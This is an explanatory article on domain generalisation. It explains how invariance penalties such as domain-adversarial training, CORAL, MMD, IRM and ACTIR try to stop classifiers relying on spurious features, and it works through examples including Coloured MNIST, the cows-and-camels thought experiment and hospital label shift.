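# Information-minimisation penalties for learning domain-invariant representations

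## Why do models rely on features that fail in new domains?

Information-minimisation penalties are terms added to a machine-learning model's training loss that grow with the amount of information its internal representation carries. Researchers use them, usually alongside training data from several sources, to make a model drop features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The wider problem is called domain generalisation. Its aim is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means good performance on data whose distribution differs from that of every training source.

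*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of an image classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reduce its training error by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

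This is a thought experiment, although later papers sometimes report it as a finding of Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). For cows, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* only shows the output of a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal.

The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest was tested on images taken on other days at those locations, and on images of the same species at nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal cut both rates by about half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at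 new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The background therefore explains only part of the failure, and lighting, viewpoint and camera type are the likely candidates for the rest. The overall mix of species is an unlikely cause because it was similar in both groups.

### The goal, and why it needs assumptions

A domain (many papers write "environment") is one source of data, such as one camera, one hospital or one year, with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a model $f$ in domain $e$ is its average loss there, $R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)]$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss over the pool. It helps to split a neural network $f$ into an encoder, which computes a vector $Z=\Phi(X)$ called the representation,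 and a final predictor, which computes the label from $Z$.

Pooling data from different domains discards information about which correlations vary between them. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that the link between "cow" and "green" depends on where the photograph was taken, but it can no longer be seen once the two collections are shuffled together.

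An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in all domains, seen and unseen. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domains, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by the average label given the feature. For an invariant feature map $\Phi^*$, the expected label $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi^*(X^e)]$ is the same function in every domain, while for a spurious one it differs between domains. Both kinds carry some information about the label, so a constant is neither.

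The usual formal goal is to do as well as possible in the worst domain:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training domains and all the others the model might meet. Arjovsky and colleagues take this set to be very large, and mention a domain in which the Sun has been switched off. One weaker goal is low average risk across domains, which is the same as low risk on a mixture of them. Most of the theory on invariance concerns the stricter goal of low worst-case risk.

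Ahuja and colleagues show that the goal is impossible without restrictions on $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. In a problem with labels 0 and 1, whatever classifier $f$ a method outputs, an unrestricted $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ can contain a domain where the correct label is always $1-f(X)$, so $f$ is wrong there on every example. More training data does not help, because the argument applies to any $f$, regardless of the data used to train it.

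Every method therefore assumes something about how unseen domains resemble seen ones. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), algorithms differ in which assumption they make and how they estimate the invariance from data. Among the theoretical works that *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) reviews, one assumes that test domains are mixtures of the training domains, and another makes causal assumptions. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training domains together contain every value of the causal factors.

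### What can change between domains

The joint distribution factorises in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)P(X)=P(X\mid Y)P(Y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different altitudes in the two countries, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same because the same physics produces it.

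In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. The shift can still make a predictor's estimates badly wrong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, that share rises to about 32%.

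The remaining case is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ itself, called concept shift or concept drift. For a shop's recommendation model, this happens when tastes change and customers with the same purchase history want different products than before. This is arguably the hardest case, because $P(Y\mid X)$ is what a supervised model estimates.

The scheme does not fit every problem cleanly. If an input never occurs in one of two domains, $P(Y\mid X)$ is undefined at that input in that domain, so it cannot be compared between the two. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift fail in this case. An example is a cow on sand when no training photograph contains one.

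The type of shift also depends on which features one conditions on. People who label photographs of cows look at the whole image and agree on the label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ for the full image hardly changes between countries. The relation between the background colour alone and the label changes a lot. A representation that keeps the background but loses the animal can therefore turn a harmless covariate shift into a harmful concept shift.

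### Coloured MNIST

Much of the research on this problem uses one synthetic data set, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The recipe has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $Y$.
3. Copy $Y$ into a colour variable and flip the copy with probability $p^e$, which is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
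4. Paint the digit red if the colour variable is 1 and green if it is 0.

| Domain | Colour agrees with the label | Digit shape agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

Shape is the invariant feature and colour the spurious one. The label noise in step 2 makes the task hard because it limits any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy, while the rule "red means 1" reaches 85% on the pooled training data. When the two cues disagree, colour is more often right in training, so a learner that minimises average training error should follow colour.

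Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks by ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in the training domains but 17.1% in the test domain, far below the 50% expected by chance. The training figure is above 85%, so the networks must also have memorised some of the noise. Networks that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test domain. The images therefore contained the information needed for a robust classifier, but ERM minimises training error, and using colour made that error lower.

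Models rely on colour partly because it correlates strongly with the label and partly because it is simple. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when a large network can fit its training data in many ways, the usual training procedures tend towards the least complex fit, and spurious cues are often easier to compute than the features that define the class. For example, detecting red takes less computation than telling a 4 from a 9.

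*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that scaling does not easily resolve reliance on spurious features, since a spurious feature that lowers the average loss still lowers it in a bigger model. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Invisible Shortcuts*, which studies the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in a photograph's pixels. They repeated the Coloured MNIST setup on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with 22 compression settings in place of two colours. They assigned each class its own setting, applied it to an adjustable share of that class's images, and gave the rest a random setting.

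Weak correlations did no noticeable harm. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images. Such correlations also occur naturally. In a web-scale collection of captioned photographs, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Someone looking at the images would not think to remove this cue by hand.

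ERM is sometimes a reasonable choice. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that if some available model could be right on every example in every domain, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, given data from enough domains. No model can be right on every example in Coloured MNIST, because its labels are deliberately noisy.

### Measuring information

The penalties in this field act on a few quantities from information theory. The entropy of a discrete variable $A$ measures the uncertainty about its value:

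$$H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

The conditional entropy $H(A\mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. The mutual information $I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from knowing $B$, and it is symmetric in $A$ and $B$. The conditional mutual information $I(A;B\mid C)=H(A\mid C)-H(A\mid B,C)$ is the same reduction when a third variable $C$ is already known.

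Two fair coin tosses, $A$ and $B$, each have entropy $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1$ bit. Knowing $B$ leaves $A$ as uncertain as before, so $I(A;B)=1-1=0$. A third variable, $C$, records whether the coins match. Knowing only $C$ also leaves $A$ as uncertain as before, so $H(A\mid C)=1$. But $B$ and $C$ together determine $A$, so $H(A\mid B,C)=0$ and $I(A;B\mid C)=1-0=1$ bit. Conditioning on $C$ therefore makes two independent variables completely dependent.

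The opposite can happen as well. $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ if, for anyone who already knows $C$, learning $B$ adds nothing about $A$. In symbols,

$$A\perp B\mid C\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(A\mid B,C)=P(A\mid C)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I(A;B\mid C)=0.$$

Coloured MNIST shows what these quantities can and cannot detect. If the two labels are equally common and the two training domains are pooled in equal parts, colour carries about 0.39 bits of information about the label and the digit group (low or high) carries about 0.19, so colour is the better feature by this measure.

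Comparing the training domains shows that colour is an unreliable feature. Let $E$ be the domain an example comes from. Given the digit group, the label is independent of the domain, $Y\perp E\mid\text{shape}$. Given the colour, it is not, since red means label 1 in 80% of cases in one domain and 90% in the other. But $I(Y;E\mid\text{colour})$ in the training data is only about 0.014 bits. A method must use this small quantity to reject colour, even though colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label.

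### Structural causal models

Most of the theory uses causal graphs to say which relations will still hold when the domain changes. A structural causal model, as Schölkopf and colleagues define it, consists of a directed acyclic graph and one equation per variable, $X_i:=f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,U_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the variable's parents in the graph (its direct causes) and the $U_i$ are mutually independent noise terms. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. The graph also implies that each variable, given its parents, is conditionally independent of every variable that is not downstream of it.

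Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, $X_1\to Y\to X_2$:

$$X_1:=\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y:=X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2:=Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. The graph implies $X_1\perp X_2\mid Y$. Each domain is an intervention on this model. The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, and an unseen domain may replace the equation for $X_2$ with anything.

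Least squares on the equally pooled training data gives the predictor $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1+\tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. Its mean squared error in training is about 0.94, against 15 for the rule $\hat Y=X_1$, so ERM selects it. In a new domain where $X_2$ is always one million, this predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ performs exactly as well as before.

Causal direction also helps explain the types of shift. Altitude ($X$) causes temperature ($Y$), so moving the weather stations does not change $P(Y\mid X)$. A disease ($Y$) causes its symptoms ($X$), so an outbreak does not change $P(X\mid Y)$. Colour in Coloured MNIST is an effect of the label, like $X_2$ here, and the equation that produces the colour can change in a new domain.

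In practice the graph is unknown, and data from a single domain may not reveal it. The reversed chain $X_1\leftarrow Y\leftarrow X_2$ implies the same conditional independence as the original, so an independence test cannot distinguish them. A second domain can help. The coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone is 1 in both training domains, while the coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other.

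## What can be required to stay the same across domains?

In the three-variable example, the regression coefficient of $Y$ on $X_1$ was the same in every domain. A neural network is not given $X_1$ as a separate input, so its training objective needs a more general condition on the representation $Z$. Researchers use three such conditions. Each is an independence statement about $Z$, the label $Y$ and the domain $D$ (called $E$ in the Coloured MNIST calculation above), so enforcing each one means driving a mutual information to zero. The names below are shortened from those in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022).

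| Name | Condition | Quantity driven to zero | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | $Z\perp D$ | $I(Z;D)$ | $Z$ has the same distribution in every domain |
| Conditional invariance | $Z\perp D\mid Y$ | $I(Z;D\mid Y)$ | Among examples with the same label, $Z$ has the same distribution in every domain |
| Sufficiency | $Y\perp D\mid Z$ | $I(Y;D\mid Z)$ | The same value of $Z$ implies the same label probabilities in every domain |

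If the domains are hospitals and the label is pneumonia, marginal invariance means that $Z$ carries no information about which hospital an X-ray came from. $Z$ then can't contain traces of the scanner. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, $Z$ can't contain a good pneumonia indicator either, because the indicator would be positive more often there. Under conditional invariance, $Z$ can differ between hospitals as far as their mix of patients does, but pneumonia patients must look the same in $Z$ at every hospital. Under sufficiency, the distribution of $Z$ can vary in any way, as long as the same $Z$ doesn't mean a 30% risk of pneumonia at one hospital and a 60% risk at another.

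In Coloured MNIST with balanced labels, digit shape satisfies all three conditions, but colour satisfies only marginal invariance. Half the digits in each training domain are red, so a representation that keeps only colour has $I(Z;D)=0$. Colour violates each of the other two conditions by about 0.014 bits. A representation that keeps both shape and colour has $I(Z;D)\approx 0.002$ bits, so a penalty on $I(Z;D)$ does little to make the network drop colour.

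The chain rule for mutual information ties the three quantities together. Expanding the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about the domain in two orders gives

$$I(Z;D)+I(Y;D\mid Z)=I(Y;D)+I(Z;D\mid Y).$$

If the label is equally common in every domain, then $I(Y;D)=0$, and conditional invariance implies both marginal invariance and sufficiency. If label frequencies differ across domains, then $I(Y;D)>0$, and marginal invariance and sufficiency cannot both hold.

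Marginal and conditional invariance also conflict when label frequencies differ across domains, so one has to choose between them. Suppose the label is binary, with frequency $p_1$ in one domain and $p_2$ in the other, and $P(Z\mid Y)$ is shared. The marginal distributions of $Z$ in the two domains then differ by $(p_1-p_2)\,[P(Z\mid Y=1)-P(Z\mid Y=0)]$. This difference is zero only if $p_1=p_2$ or if $Z$ carries no information about the label.

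### The bound behind alignment

Most early methods enforced marginal invariance, usually called alignment. They came from domain adaptation, a related problem in which the learner has labelled examples from a source domain $S$ and unlabelled examples from the target domain $T$ where it will be used. The theoretical argument for alignment is based on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues.

The bound needs a distance between domains that a learner can estimate. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, it uses the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often two classifiers disagree:

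$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|P_S(h\neq h')-P_T(h\neq h')\big|.$$

Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of $h$ in the two domains, and let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest total error $\lambda^*=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$. Then, leaving out a term for finite samples,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda^*.$$

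The bound follows from adding three inequalities. If $h$ is wrong on a target example, then either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+P_T(h\ne h^*)$. The target disagreement $P_T(h\ne h^*)$ exceeds the source disagreement $P_S(h\ne h^*)$ by at most half the distance. In the source domain, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P_S(h\ne h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

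We can measure $\varepsilon_S(h)$ with source labels and the distance without any labels. An encoder that brings the two domains together while the classifier stays accurate on the source therefore reduces two of the three terms. Measuring $\lambda^*$ requires target labels, and alignment methods do not try to reduce it, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Domain-adversarial training

A practical way to estimate a distance of this kind is to train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss and 2 when it is always right. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, put such a classifier inside the network. Their design has an encoder, a label head that predicts $Y$ from $Z$, and a domain head that predicts $D$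 from $Z$. One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes $Z$ for some source examples and some target examples.
2. The label head predicts the labels of the source examples, with loss $\mathcal{L}_y$.
3. The domain head predicts the domain of every example, with loss $\mathcal{L}_d$.
4. Each head adjusts its own weights to lower its own loss.
5. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_y-\lambda\mathcal{L}_d$, which keeps $Z$ useful for the label and makes the domain harder to recognise.

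Standard software computes gradients for a single loss that every weight reduces, but here the domain head is trained to reduce the domain-classification loss and the encoder to increase it. The paper's solution is a gradient reversal layer between the two, which passes $Z$ forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the way back. The domain head is not needed after training.

If $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible domain head has average loss $H(D\mid Z)$. Since $I(Z;D)=H(D)-H(D\mid Z)$, raising this minimum loss lowers the mutual information. A real domain head has a higher loss than the best one, so $H(D)$ minus its loss underestimates $I(Z;D)$. If a domain head performs at chance, $Z$ may contain no information about the domain, or the head may be too weak or too poorly trained to find it.

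In a toy experiment, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking half-moons of points as the source data and the same shape rotated by 35° as the target. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. A domain-adversarial network of the same size classified both domains without error. This case is about as favourable to alignment as possible, because the rotation leaves each class closest to its counterpart and both domains contain the classes in equal numbers.

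With several labelled training domains and no target data, the same method aligns the training domains with one another. Because every domain has labels, the domain head can also work separately within each class, which makes it possible to require conditional invariance. This is harder in domain adaptation because the target labels are missing.

### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

Adversarial training is a contest between two parts of a network, and such contests can be unstable. An alternative is to compute a distance between the two sets of representations directly and add it to the loss. Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016) compares covariances. If $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of a $d$-dimensional $Z$ in the two domains, the penalty is

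$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries. With one feature whose variance is 4 in the source and 1 in the target, the penalty is $\tfrac14(4-1)^2=2.25$. In this form it ignores the means, so a feature that is always 10 units higher in one domain costs nothing; a term for the squared difference in means closes that gap. The penalty also has a trivial minimum, a constant $Z$, whose covariance is zero everywhere. The longer account by Sun and colleagues, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), accordingly warns that the loss may produce degenerate features on its own, and combines it with the classification loss.

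Two distributions can share their means and covariances and still differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers every such difference. As *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (2016) defines it, MMD is the largest gap between the averages of any function $f$ in a chosen class over the two distributions. If the class is rich enough, the gap is zero only when the distributions are identical. For suitable classes the search over $f$ has a closed form in terms of a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two points are:

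$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w),$$

with $z,z'$ drawn from one domain and $w,w'$ from the other. In words, it is the average similarity within each domain minus twice the similarity across them. Suppose a feature is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability in the source and always $0$ in the target. The means agree, but with the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ the formula gives $0.57+1-1.21\approx0.35$.

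Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, apply this kind of matching to several of a network's later layers at once, reasoning that later layers are more specialised and transfer less well. For conditional invariance, one computes the MMD within each class and sums the results.

Sufficiency needs different tools because it concerns the distribution of the label given $Z$. The best known is IRM, which seeks a representation for which the same predictor is optimal in every training domain.

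### What alignment costs when label frequencies differ

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that low source error and perfect alignment do not guarantee low target error. Their counterexample uses a one-dimensional input $x$. In the source domain, $x$ is uniform on $[-1,0]$ and the label is 1 when $x$ is above $-\tfrac12$. In the target domain, $x$ is uniform on $[1,2]$ and the label is 1 when $x$ is below $\tfrac32$. A rule that assigns label 1 only between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ is correct in both domains, so $\lambda^*=0$.

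If the encoder adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both domains become uniform on $[0,1]$ and are perfectly aligned. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier on $Z$ is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its source and target error rates add up to 1. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1, which makes the bound useless.

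Labels are balanced in both domains here, so label frequencies do not cause the failure. As with the two coins and the matching variable, the half of the interval and the domain are independent, but together they determine the label. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on moving robot policies from simulation to reality, calls this failure cross-label matching. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a similar example by Johansson and colleagues, whose bound includes a term for how invertible the encoder is. That term, like $\lambda^*$, cannot be observed.

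When label frequencies differ, alignment forces errors whatever encoder is used. Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have pneumonia, and X-rays reveal it perfectly. Take 1,000 patients from each. If $Z$ has the same distribution at both hospitals, any predictor that uses only $Z$ flags the same expected number of patients, $k$, at each. It makes at least $|k-100|$ errors at A and at least $|k-500|$ at B. With $k=100$, it may make no errors at A but misses at least 400 cases at B. With $k=300$, it raises at least 200 false alarms at A and misses at least 200 cases at B. The total is at least 400 for any $k$, although a classifier on the raw images could make no errors.

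The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers imperfect alignment as well. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. When two domains are pooled in equal parts, this divergence equals the mutual information with $D$, so the result becomes

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{I(Y;D)}-\sqrt{I(Z;D)}\Big)^2\qquad\text{if } I(Y;D)\ge I(Z;D).$$

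The square root of the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the source labels and the target labels is at most the sum of three distances. The distance from the source labels to the source predictions is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}$, and the distance from the target predictions to the target labels is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$. The distance between the source and target predictions is at most $\sqrt{I(Z;D)}$, because computing predictions from $Z$ cannot increase the divergence between the domains. If the labels are far apart and the representations are close together, at least one of the errors must therefore be large.

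For the two hospitals, $I(Y;D)=H(0.3)-\tfrac12[H(0.1)+H(0.5)]\approx0.147$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. Under perfect alignment, the theorem implies that the two error rates sum to at least 7.3%. This bound is correct but weak, since direct counting gives at least 40%. The theorem is more useful for showing that a classifier with no errors at either hospital needs a $Z$ with at least 0.147 bits of information about the hospital. A penalty that pushes $I(Z;D)$ below that level must therefore cause errors at one or both hospitals.

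*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), by an overlapping group of researchers, concludes that better alignment means worse joint error when label distributions differ. Strictly, better alignment raises a lower bound on the joint error, and the error itself may be well above that bound. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides some support. They ran domain-adversarial training on four transfers between three digit collections with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. The different label frequencies could explain the decline, but classes swapping places, as in the counterexample, would produce much the same pattern.

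### Which condition fits which causal graph

If the conditions conflict, the formulas alone cannot determine which one to use. Wang and Veitch argue that the choice depends on the causal graph. They start with a screening program for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand. The room lighting, the state of the camera and the use of eye drops all affected the photographs. None of these causes the disease, but they can correlate with it, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly.

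Their model has a nuisance factor $N$, such as lighting, that affects the input but not the label, and a hidden confounder $U$ that affects both $N$ and $Y$. Only the distribution of $U$ changes between domains. The goal is a representation that would stay the same if only $N$ were changed. It can use only $X^{\perp}$, the part of the input that $N$ does not affect. They prove that every problem of this form belongs to one of three families, which differ in how a change of domain affects $X^{\perp}$ and $Y$.

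| Family | Key path | Condition that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | $D\to U\to Y\to X^{\perp}$ | $Z\perp D\mid Y$ | Disease from a retinal photograph |
| Confounded outcome | $D\to U\to Y\leftarrow X^{\perp}$ | $Z\perp D$ | Helpfulness of a product review |
| Confounded descendant | $D\to U\to X^{\perp}\to Y$ | $Y\perp D\mid Z$ | Disease from tests that include its causes |

In the anti-causal family, the domain influences $X^{\perp}$ only through the label, so $X^{\perp}$ is independent of the domain once the label is fixed. In the confounded-descendant family, the domain influences the label only through $X^{\perp}$, so the label is independent of the domain once $X^{\perp}$ is fixed.

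The confounded-outcome family differs from the others because conditioning on the label can create a difference between domains that was not there before. For example, whether readers call a review helpful depends on its text and on their mood, which varies between books and electronics. Text and product type can therefore be independent across all reviews but dependent among the helpful ones. Penalising that dependence removes good features.

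Wang and Veitch state the last row of the table for every representation that $N$ does not affect. This is too broad, because a constant representation is unaffected by $N$ but violates sufficiency whenever label frequencies differ across domains. The row holds if $Z$ keeps all the information in $X^{\perp}$ about the label, so an encoder that discards some of that information can violate sufficiency. More generally, a good representation must satisfy the right condition, but satisfying it does not prove that a representation is good.

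A good representation also does not always give a good predictor in a new domain. It does in the confounded-descendant family, but the confounded-outcome family offers no guarantee without further assumptions, because $U$ acts on the label directly and can change how $X^{\perp}$ relates to it. In the anti-causal family, the error rate within each class stays the same and only the class proportions change, so the overall error can change. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones has an overall error of 3.8% where 10% of patients are sick and 11% where half are.

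An idealised form of data augmentation works for all three families. If a developer could show the network every training photograph under every possible lighting and require the same $Z$ each time, the network would learn to ignore lighting regardless of the graph. But someone has to know the nuisance factors and be able to simulate them without changing anything relevant. Recolouring a photograph of a bird, for example, may make it look like another species.

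### What the wrong condition does

A small experiment in the same paper's appendix isolates the problem. The label and two features each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while $X_2$ agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. This is Coloured MNIST without the images, except that label frequencies also vary, with $+1$ making up between 10% and 90% of each training domain.

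In the first version, the label causes both features. The good feature, $X_1$, then violates sufficiency because, when $X_1=+1$, the label is $+1$ in 25% of cases in one training domain and 96% in another. IRM, which enforces a relaxed form of sufficiency, fails to discard $X_2$, and the predictor it learned would be right on only 42.5% of test examples. Reweighting the data so that labels are equally common in each domain fixes this and raises accuracy to the optimal 75%.

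In the second version, $X_1$ causes the label, and the results reverse. Plain IRM finds $X_1$. Reweighting by label distorts the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ by a different amount in each domain, and the method learns a predictor that outputs zero for every input. This is somewhat concerning because practitioners often balance classes by habit, and that step can decide whether the method works.

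*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in real text. The researchers penalised dependence on a recorded nuisance attribute instead of the domain, using MMD either overall or within each class. One task was to predict from an Amazon review whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance. The product shapes the text, so the task is anti-causal and the within-class penalty is the right one. That penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones, whereas the overall penalty made them more sensitive than before. When the task was to predict helpfulness votes, which the text causes, the overall penalty was the one that improved accuracy under shift.

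A mismatched penalty can also fail to help. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "not" are a well-known false cue for contradiction. The within-class penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, but the overall penalty did no better than ordinary training.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every way in which a nuisance attribute can relate to the label. The user of their algorithm, CACM, specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM then derives the matching condition and penalises violations with MMD. They tested the choice of condition on photographs of toys in which the correlation between lighting and toy type changes across domains.

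| Condition imposed on $Z$ and lighting | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent | 72.7% |
| Independent given the domain | 76.2% |
| Independent given the label | 79.7% |
| Independent given the label and the domain | 85.4% |

The last row is the correct condition here because different domains contain different toys, so even the invariant features vary with the domain. All the other conditions beat ERM in this table, although the paper describes them as harmful. The harm appears when the penalty is strong, where accuracy under a wrong condition falls below 40%. The researchers tuned every method on data that resembled the test domain, which would have led them to avoid such settings.

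In their Coloured MNIST experiments, choosing the right invariance condition was not enough to improve on ERM, which scored 30.9% in the test domain. Methods for marginal invariance did no better, as expected: 29.7% for MMD, 28.5% for CORAL and 20.7% for domain-adversarial training. Conditional invariance excludes colour in theory, but it reached only 29.4% with MMD and 30.8% with the adversarial version. A likely reason is that the training domains provide only weak evidence that colour is unreliable. CACM scored 70.4%, but its penalty also used the colour of every digit. Knowing the nuisance attribute makes the problem much easier than knowing only the domain.

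### When the label causes every feature

Many classification tasks are anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the input, as when a tumour changes the tissue. The common advice to predict from the causes of the label is hard to apply here because the input contains none. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, trace the difficulty to how much the theory lets a new domain change. More features stay invariant when the set of possible domains is narrower. If a new domain may replace the equation for any effect of the label, as in the three-variable example, no effect is safe to use. If only the distribution of the hidden confounder can change, effects that the nuisance factor does not influence keep their relation to the label and can be used.

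Their method, ACTIR, learns the stable and the unstable features side by side. The predictor for domain $e$ is

$$f^e(X)=g(X)+M^e h(X),$$

where $g$ is shared by all domains, $h$ is a representation of the unstable part, and the matrix $M^e$ is fitted separately in each domain. Under the anti-causal graph, and if the stable part does not itself influence the unstable part, $g(X)$ and $h(X)$ are independent given the label. Training penalises a simple correlation that this independence would make zero. In a new domain one can use $g$ alone, or fit a new linear layer from a few labelled examples and get some use out of the unstable features too.

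On Jiang and Veitch's version of Coloured MNIST, $g$ alone scored 70.3% in the test domain, against 60.0% for IRM and 28.2% for ERM. Fine-tuning on ten labelled test examples raised ACTIR's score to 85.3% and barely changed the other two. Colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time in that domain, so it predicts the label very well once a model has learned to reverse it. The comparison somewhat favours all the invariant methods, because Jiang and Veitch tuned them on a validation domain where colour was already wrong 80% of the time.

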